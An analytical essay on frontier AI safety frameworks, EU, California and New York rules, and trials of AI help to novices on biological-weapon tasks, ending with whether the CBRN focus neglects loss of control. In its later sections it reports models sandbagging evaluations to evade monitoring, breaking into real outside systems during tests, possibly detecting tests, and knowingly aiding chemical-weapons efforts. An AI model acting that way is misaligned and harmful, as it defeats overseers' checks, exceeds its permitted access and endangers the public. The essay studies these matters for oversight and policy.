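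OpenAI has set no thresholds for long-range autonomy or undermining safeguards. The Decoder reported that a capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, including measurability, to get a threshold. The company therefore cannot give loss of control its own threshold until someone finds a way to measure it, however severe the danger. Its threshold for AI self-improvement covers some of the same risks.

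Google comes closest to a threshold. The lower tier of its framework includes a "stealth and situational awareness" level for models that might act without people noticing and understand their own circumstances, such as whether they are being tested. At this level, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use. This is stricter than the rule for weapons, which does not cover internal use, and it makes sense because a model could escape control before any customer uses it. But Google may also accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it harmful. A capable model with no inclination to deceive is less dangerous, but this exception relies on measuring tendencies, which is much harder than measuring knowledge of biology.

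### The European Code

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Officials presume that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

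Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. The signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

This formally gives loss of control the same status as weapons. But the Code leaves each company to write its own levels and does not explain how to measure loss of control, for which the companies have found no good measure. The CBRN entry is also broader than any company threshold for novices, because it covers both accidents and attacks, and includes making an attack more damaging as well as easier.

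Signatories must also look for systemic risks outside the four. If measurable levels do not suit one of these risks, a company may use another standard to decide whether it is acceptable. This allowance is sensible because a company that has just discovered a danger is unlikely to have a test for it.

A signatory sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. It publishes summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk, so the public sees less than the regulator. It must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026.

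Legal requirements have already led OpenAI to list the full CBRN category, which it had earlier narrowed. In May 2026, the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the European Code and California's law. It lists CBRN, including radiological and nuclear weapons, as a systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its Preparedness Framework, which has no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, remained the foundation of its approach.

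### California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. California's legislators defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
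- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This list is closed, unlike the one in Executive Order 14110. If a model gave power grid operators bad advice and hundreds of people died, the harm would be large enough, but the incident would probably fall outside the definition. With a closed list, companies facing penalties know exactly what they must plan for, but the law covers only the listed examples.

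The law does not prescribe any test. A large developer must publish its framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident can qualify even if nobody was hurt, for example when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

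This reporting duty may do more to address loss of control than the thresholds do. A company must tell the state when something serious has happened, even if it never decided in advance how much deception is too much. But the company must first notice the deception, and a sufficiently skilled model might avoid detection.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises to "consider" a pause, for example, it is hard to prove that the company broke its promise.

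New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely, with the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California's usual deadline. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

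| Document | CBRN | Loss of control | Unlisted risks | Consequence for CBRN | Consequence for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Named, without a measurable limit | Risk reports may cover more than the listed risks | Maintain existing safeguards or better | Report on abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| OpenAI's framework | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | On the research list, without a threshold | Can join the list if they meet five criteria | Safeguards before release | None fixed |
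| Google's framework | Thresholds for all four types | Lower-tier threshold for stealth and awareness | Promise to keep looking | Acceptable risk before outside release | Acceptable risk before release or high-risk internal use |
| EU Code | Named; company sets measurable levels | Named; company sets measurable levels | Duty to look for them | No release unless the company judges the risk acceptable | The same |
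| SB 53 | Named; company sets thresholds | Named; company sets thresholds | None | Follow own framework; report incidents | The same |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | None | As in California, with faster reporting | The same |

All three laws attach the same consequence to both dangers, while each company treats the two differently. The laws can treat them alike because they leave the details to the companies.

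At the federal level, the comparable promises are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments concern how a company is run, so they could help with a danger whether or not anyone had listed it.

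Anthropic's chief executive now wants legislation that relies less on lists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress. The last two would slow the arrival of every dangerous ability, including those without a threshold. Anthropic's own policy already allowed it to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development.

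### How outsiders compare the frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve company policies. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and nine specified how often to run evaluations. All twelve had some mechanism for accountability. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the figures predate the 2026 rewrite.

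A count like this shows that thresholds had become normal, but it doesn't measure their quality, since a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies wrote their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on private tests that nobody else can check.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure quality more directly. In December 2025, they graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

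The researchers graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They mainly judged whether a commitment was present, and their scoring was partly subjective. Aviation and nuclear power have also had decades of accidents to learn from. Anthropic and Google have since published new versions of their documents, which may deserve different scores.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. On loss of control, most described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

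Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to find risks that nobody had yet identified. Stelling and colleagues observe that the frameworks concentrate on predefined categories, such as CBRN, and lack a process for detecting new ones. One such process is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any way a model could cause serious harm rather than working from a list. A company could satisfy California's law without doing this. A signatory to the European Code must search for further risks in some form but decides how thoroughly to look.

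## How a CBRN threshold is turned into tests, and what the tests show

A company with a biological threshold has to decide whether a model would help a novice cause mass casualties. No test can measure this directly, so testers use substitutes. The easiest to run is a set of multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer in minutes without any novice taking part.

The ideal experiment would use real weapons, but Karnofsky rules it out as impractical. Even that experiment would show only how often attempts succeed, not how many people would make an attempt.

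| Substitute | What testers observe | What they assume | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Novices doing practical work on something harmless | The harmless work is about as hard as the dangerous work | Getting materials, avoiding the police, releasing the weapon |
| Planning exercise | Written attack plans | Expert graders can tell which plans would work | Practical skill |
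| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can get out of a model | A novice could get the same help and use it | The novice's mistakes |
| Question set | Correct answers | Someone who had the answers could do the work | The user |

To judge whether a harmless task is as hard as the real one, testers need to know about real weapons programmes, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Anthropic has acknowledged that these restrictions limit its understanding of who might attack and which abilities they would need, in a passage reproduced in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

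Red-teaming has a different weakness, because the specialists who do it know what to ask and notice wrong answers. They can find out what a model knows, but not what a beginner would achieve with it. Transformer reports that the models of late 2025 and early 2026 generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement.

These substitutes can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A trial that supplies a fully equipped laboratory makes the novice's job easier than an attacker's would be, while a trial that ends after a few weeks makes it harder. Testers therefore can't correct a result by adding a safety margin in one direction.

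### Limit evals

Karnofsky calls the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice *limit evals*. He has in mind tests that researchers could carry out within a year or so. For the novice threshold, one such test might have a model guide an amateur through an entire harmless project as difficult as making a weapon.

A limit eval helps designers create tests that are easier to run, since they can check for any single skill a model would need to pass the limit eval. It is also a fallback for when models pass all of those tests.

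A model that passed a limit eval might still be of little use to a real attacker, because a controlled trial differs from real-world conditions in many ways. But testers would have no harder test to run. Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume that the model may well have the capability, and adopt costly safeguards. Under this rule, when a company acts depends partly on which tests researchers can afford to run.

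When Karnofsky proposed this in December 2024, he warned that easy tests would stop being informative as models improved. By the summer of 2025, models were scoring near the maximum on one of the main sets of written questions about biological threats.

### Plans and questions, 2024–2025

A RAND study of January 2024 tested whether language models help people plan a biological attack. It randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant benefit from the models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in 64 per cent of such studies. With so few teams, however, RAND could easily have missed a moderate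 effect. The models dated from summer 2023, and some refused to help.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It gave half of them a research version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse requests. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the model improved the accuracy of their answers mildly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experts gained 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students gained 0.25. If experts do gain more, a threshold that concerns only novices could miss the people a model helps first.

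In spring 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. It was designed to test practical knowledge usually learned at the bench. In the version that developers commonly use, a model must pick out every true statement from a list and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own fields, even with internet access. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of them. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring about 52 per cent.

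Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the result initially shocked the team. Götting's explanation is that people call this knowledge "tacit" because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can. If so, some of what looked like manual skill was information. But even if a model can explain why an experiment failed, a beginner may not be able to describe the failure accurately enough to get that explanation.

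When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that people in its own trials who were planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. It had judged beforehand that a fivefold gain would mean significant extra risk. A ratio like this depends heavily on how well people do unaided. The group without the model scored 25 per cent, so if the maximum was 100 per cent, even a perfect score with the model would have been only a fourfold gain.

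In a separate series of tests, Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' written laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under the twofold level Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have done worse because it detected that it was being tested.

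### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Before 2025, hands-on trials were rare and usually had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a much larger one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

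The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off. The participants received no training in laboratory techniques and had to work out which materials to use from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

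The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

A difference of one person is not evidence that models are useless, because the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The chance was that low because far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them.

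Other measures favoured the group with models, though less conclusively. In the task of growing human cells, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

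Among studies with public results, this one comes closest to a limit eval, but it falls well short of Karnofsky's description. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to join the steps into one continuous project. Karnofsky's novice also has about six months, and more participants might have finished with that much time. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

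### Why the knowledge scores were so much higher

A computer-based trial published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the question sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

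Participants in the trial knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online. But these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large, and the models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practice. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show techniques that are hard to put into words.

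Another explanation is that novices use models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the people using them. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may replace the model's correct answer with a wrong one. In the study, 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, so safeguards were apparently not the main obstacle.

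A closer look at the laboratory trial supports a third explanation, that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to study one task that began with a choice of materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that practical skill was the main barrier.

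But many of the 56 had requested several materials, both right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41 per cent of the 29, compared with 21 per cent of the 56. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task.

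That figure is probably too optimistic, because people who choose materials carefully may also be more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the models clearly failed at a part of the job that requires no manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. A repeat of the trial with newer models could therefore find a larger effect, though how much larger is unknown.

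### Planning trials in 2026

Most of the newer trials test plans, which people can write in hours or days. In a study at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues had non-experts plan attacks in all four CBRN domains. Some wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day, some had a model from the start, and others never had one. This let the researchers measure separately how much a model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

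The only confirmed gain was for radiological weapons, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds do not cover. This shows that a model does not necessarily help most in the domain with the most severe consequences. The companies may still have been right to leave radiological weapons out, since a better-planned radiological attack may still kill relatively few people, and the study tested only one company's unreleased model.

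Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial with a different comparison. The AI developer gave ten novices its own model, Beam, and ten others a rival model, Kimi K3. Each novice had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection wanted to know how much danger Beam would add to what was already available. A trial like this cannot show whether both models are dangerous. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though the company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

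Companies rely on such short exercises partly because long trials take too much time. Active Site's results came out in February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that rigorous long-term trials don't fit commercial release schedules. It recommends a separate programme of trials, ideally every six months, to check whether the quick tests predict practical results. The main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, rather than cost.

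### What companies did without a clear answer

Anthropic had to choose safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before the laboratory trial began. It could not show that the model had crossed its threshold for helping novices, but unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out either. It therefore applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2025, treating GPT-5 as "High" in biology although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold.

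| Model | Date | The company's conclusion on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Lower threshold treated as crossed, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Threshold not reached |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Lower threshold still treated as crossed; higher one harder to rule out |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Still treated as High |
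| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Lower threshold still treated as crossed; higher one not crossed |

Anterola and colleagues collected most of these conclusions from company reports. The conclusions are decisions about safeguards more than they are measurements. OpenAI began treating GPT-5 as High in August 2025, but in December it still described the newer GPT-5.2 as only "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

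The laboratory trial later found no significant benefit from models of Claude Opus 4's generation, but it was too small to rule out a doubling of a novice's chances. The result therefore does not establish that Anthropic acted too early, and Anthropic had to decide without it. If a company waits for proof of the danger, that proof may come from an attack. GovAI similarly concludes that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Acting early mostly burdens legitimate biologists whose questions the filters block.

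The wording of the higher threshold, which concerned weapons far worse than past catastrophes, became a problem. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on such weapons. It did not conclude that the threshold had been crossed, because it argued that this reading did not match the risks its policy was about. It said it would probably revise the wording. In the narrower July 2026 version, the test is whether a model could replace a leading specialist.

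Anthropic may well be right about the risk, since a model can help significantly with part of a project that will still fail. In its trial of Mythos Preview, experts found no plan that was both much better because of the model and likely to succeed. But a threshold cannot constrain a company very tightly if the company reinterprets its wording after seeing the results. Anthropic again concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but it still added protections against the danger that threshold covers.

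Testers also have to consider whether a model is performing as well as it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes any low score less reassuring, though it does not show that Astra underperforms on biology tests without instructions to do so.

### From a trial result to expected harm

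Even a perfect trial would supply only the chance of success in Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm, and not the number of attempts or the harm from each success. Suppose that there are 10 attempts a year, that a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. These figures are invented. The expected increase is

10 × (0.03 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 200 deaths a year

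With one attempt a year the increase would be 20 deaths, and with 100 attempts it would be 2,000. The trial result is the same in all three cases, so a company that knows only how much its model helps could misjudge the harm by a factor of 100.

The laboratory trial's result is uncertain. It estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74-fold to 2.62-fold. If that improvement applied to a whole attack, with the same 10 attempts, 1% starting chance and 1,000 deaths, it would mean 42 more deaths a year. Across the plausible range, the result would run from 26 fewer deaths to 162 more.

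Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages, from planning to releasing the weapon. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. This limits how much a model can add where people already do well. If a novice has an 80% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect advice would raise the overall chance by only a quarter. If the same novice has a 1% chance at a practical stage, raising it to 3% would triple the overall chance.

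Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where information is the main obstacle, and models have almost reached the maximum score on some of these tests. The later stages depend more on physical materials and practical skill, and there is no accepted test for how much AI helps with them. These stages may become easier if laboratory automation and specialised design software turn some practical problems into ones that information can solve. An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage, which makes it easier than any one of them suggests.

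In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues could not set a numerical limit for biological risk, partly because of these gaps. For cyberattacks, researchers have records of real incidents and can watch models try to break into a simulated network from start to finish. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of attempts, success or harm against experience. There is also no biological test that covers the whole process, is trusted by outside experts and is still hard enough for the best models.

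They did describe a limit that might be used once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, with ranges for their uncertainty, and a simulation would combine the estimates. Safeguards would become compulsory if the model raised the chance of success by some agreed factor, such as two, and the gain came from the stages that currently stop attackers. This limit would be meant for mass-casualty attacks, and an attack could kill more than 50 people, the figure in California's law, and still be far smaller than those.

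The plan relies heavily on expert judgement, but experts predicted the results of the laboratory trial poorly. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast those results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with models would complete the central tasks, and about 5 per cent did. Virologists predicted 40 per cent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields, came closest with 16 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but people who know a task well may underestimate how hard it is for a beginner.

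Before they saw the results, the same forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the estimate was 0.7 per cent. The forecasters evidently expected the danger to grow by a smaller factor than novices' success in the laboratory, perhaps because much of the risk they had in mind comes from laboratory accidents or from attackers who are already skilled.

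### Intermediate warning levels

A threshold that describes a finished weapon is hard to apply to partial evidence. Testers would need evidence about the whole process to show that a model has crossed it, and they can't ethically collect that evidence. A company can argue that the model has not crossed it just by pointing to one step where the model's help is doubtful. Even an honest company will therefore tend to conclude that a high threshold has not been crossed.

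Some people who work on AI safety have proposed intermediate warning levels to correct this. Companies would keep their existing thresholds and add earlier ones that depend on results they can measure, such as how long novices take to finish a task or how often a person has to correct the model. For example, a company might promise to tighten access to a model if it halved the time novices needed for a difficult laboratory step. The company would set the figure before seeing the results, which would make them harder to explain away, and it would have to justify any decision not to act once a model reached that level.

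The main difficulty is choosing the right steps. Anterola and colleagues warn that gains in planning and knowledge, where scores are already high, could trigger their own proposed limit without any real change in an attacker's chance of success. A company would then tighten its safeguards repeatedly for little benefit, and might start to treat warnings as routine. Tying levels to the practical stages would avoid this problem, but those stages lack accepted tests.

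Small trials would also make the warnings inconsistent. If Anthropic had set a level at a 1.9-fold improvement in experts' protocols, Opus 4.5 would have reached it and Opus 4.6 might not have, perhaps only because different people took part. Larger trials would be more consistent, but too slow to keep up with model releases. Anthropic gave up fixed test scores partly because a model could reach them well before it was dangerous. Supporters of intermediate levels would reply that these levels are meant to be reached before a model is dangerous, and that the response can be mild, such as closer monitoring or a larger trial.

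Google's lower tier of thresholds already applies part of this idea, but its testers still have to decide which test results count as "significant".

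## Does the focus on CBRN leave the general danger neglected?

Intermediate warning levels would make biological thresholds more precise, but they would also give testers even more biology to do. Some critics think that CBRN weapons already take up so much attention that people neglect the general danger from capable AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Attention and testing effort are limited.
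2. They go disproportionately to CBRN.
3. CBRN safeguards do little against other routes to catastrophe.
4. Companies and officials treat a pass on the CBRN tests as permission to proceed.

The premises support two separate complaints. The first is that CBRN work displaces work on other dangers without protecting against them. The second is that CBRN tests create false assurance, because people relax after a model passes them even though they reveal little about other dangers. A company with unlimited staff would avoid the first problem but could still have the second. Both complaints are much weaker if CBRN safeguards also help against other dangers.

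### How limited is the effort?

Even a rich company can run short of time for safety work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff preparing material for METR found those transcripts, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

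Specialists in one danger often can't work on another. A virologist who writes laboratory questions has no special skill at detecting deception, so cancelling the biology tests would not produce more tests for deception. Budgets can also grow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier, a program that labels what a model is doing. It monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, and when it detects one, it blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

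The premise that work on one danger takes resources from another is much stronger for resources that all dangers share. The engineers who built Anthropic's escape classifier could have improved a biology filter instead. All tests share the same computing time and the same weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and executives and legislators must divide their attention among all risks. Extra effort may also come late, as when Anthropic built its escape classifier after its models had already reached real systems.

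### Does CBRN get more than its share?

Critics who call the effort disproportionate need some sense of what would be proportionate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organisations to divide their effort according to expected harm. The study also gives a rough idea of how experts see that harm.

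In the autumn of 2025, 272 experts in 37 countries took part in a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. Participants answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophe, meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

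On average, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. This category is close to the general capability concern. It covers systems that can deceive people, develop weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own aims or an accident. The experts gave 21.0 per cent to weapons and cyberattacks, a category that includes hacking and autonomous weapons as well as CBRN. By the ISO standard, therefore, CBRN alone should not get more effort than the general danger.

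The two categories overlap, however, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. The margins of error are also several points wide, and the experts rated only risks in their own fields, which they may be inclined to rate highly. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures would work, and a company might reasonably spend more on the smaller of two risks if it knew how to reduce that one.

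Experts in the study expected practical, cost-effective measures to lower the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent in both categories, which suggests they did not regard weapons as much easier to deal with. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher initial estimates had more room to fall.

These figures measure concern but not where the effort goes. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring effort by counting test questions. They took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, most of which large developers commonly report, and had a language model sort them by the capabilities and tendencies relevant to the EU's Code of Practice.

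| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| CBRN capability | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The zeros are striking, but the model that sorted the questions may have missed a few relevant ones, since it missed about a quarter of the capability labels that human experts had given a sample. Prandi and colleagues also sorted the questions by broad type of risk and assigned 844, or 0.4 per cent, to loss of control. But 813 of those concern misalignment with human intent and mostly test knowledge of ethical theory, so a model could answer them all correctly and still disobey its developer.

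This does not support the claim that CBRN gets too much attention, because 17 questions out of nearly 195,000 is very few. Public benchmarks have few questions on either weapons or loss of control, and concentrate on falsehoods and bias. The companies do most of their CBRN testing through expert red-teaming, trials with novices and specialist question sets such as SecureBio's. Prandi and colleagues left out all of these, along with the companies' private tests for deception and sabotage.

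Company documents are more direct evidence, at least for Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) states that the company's scaling policy had so far come into force "primarily to address risks related to high-stakes human misuse", which supports the critics' account of the early years. The emphasis has since changed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed sabotage by its own models before any other threat, and in April it published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview.

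A long report does not prove that many people worked on the problem. To measure whether CBRN work displaces other safety work, researchers would need to know how companies and government institutes divide their staff, money and computing time, and how they would otherwise have used the share that goes to CBRN. Neither the Delphi study nor *Bench-2-CoP* contains this information. It is plausible that the focus on CBRN left the general danger neglected in the period up to 2025, but this evidence does not establish it.

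### Which safeguards carry over?

Karnofsky's best example of a shared safeguard is security for a model's weights, which keeps out thieves whatever they want the model for. The same security also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

But a rival can obtain much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its models, attributes more than 151 million exchanges made for this purpose between May and July to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a distilled model can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges hardly mention those subjects, and it does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic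 has a commercial reason to stress this danger because it competes with Alibaba, but distillation still seriously limits the protection that securing weights can provide.

Filters are far more specific. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could have catastrophic effects. Claude showed little resistance to two researchers who used it to study or redesign toxins, and Anthropic says "this was by design". The company had to launch new classifiers for high-yield explosives and other weapons development after it found groups that had used Claude to write weapons software.

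Developers can screen users as well as questions. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to people whose identity and institution it has checked, and that it must keep some usage records to detect abuse. Such checks can also expose hackers and fraudsters, but they offer little protection against a model that acts against its developer's wishes while working for a legitimate user.

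| Safeguard | Novice seeking a known weapon | Expert developing a new toxin | Rival or thief who wants the model | Model acting against its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological filter | Direct protection | Little | None for a stolen or distilled copy | None |
| Secure weights | Prevents theft of an unfiltered copy | The same | Direct protection, except from distillation | Makes escape harder |
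| Checks on users | Some | Some | Some, against distillation | Little |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | Little | Little | Little | Direct protection |

The focus on CBRN therefore leaves the general danger neglected in work on filters, but not in work on security. Whether it does so at a particular company depends on how that company divides its effort between the two.

Conversely, a developer that tests only for general misbehaviour might still find some CBRN problems. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported on a sabotage assessment that dealt mainly with what models do without malicious instructions. In some tests where they operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts to develop chemical weapons. A test of chemistry knowledge could not have shown this, because the problem was the models'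 willingness to help.

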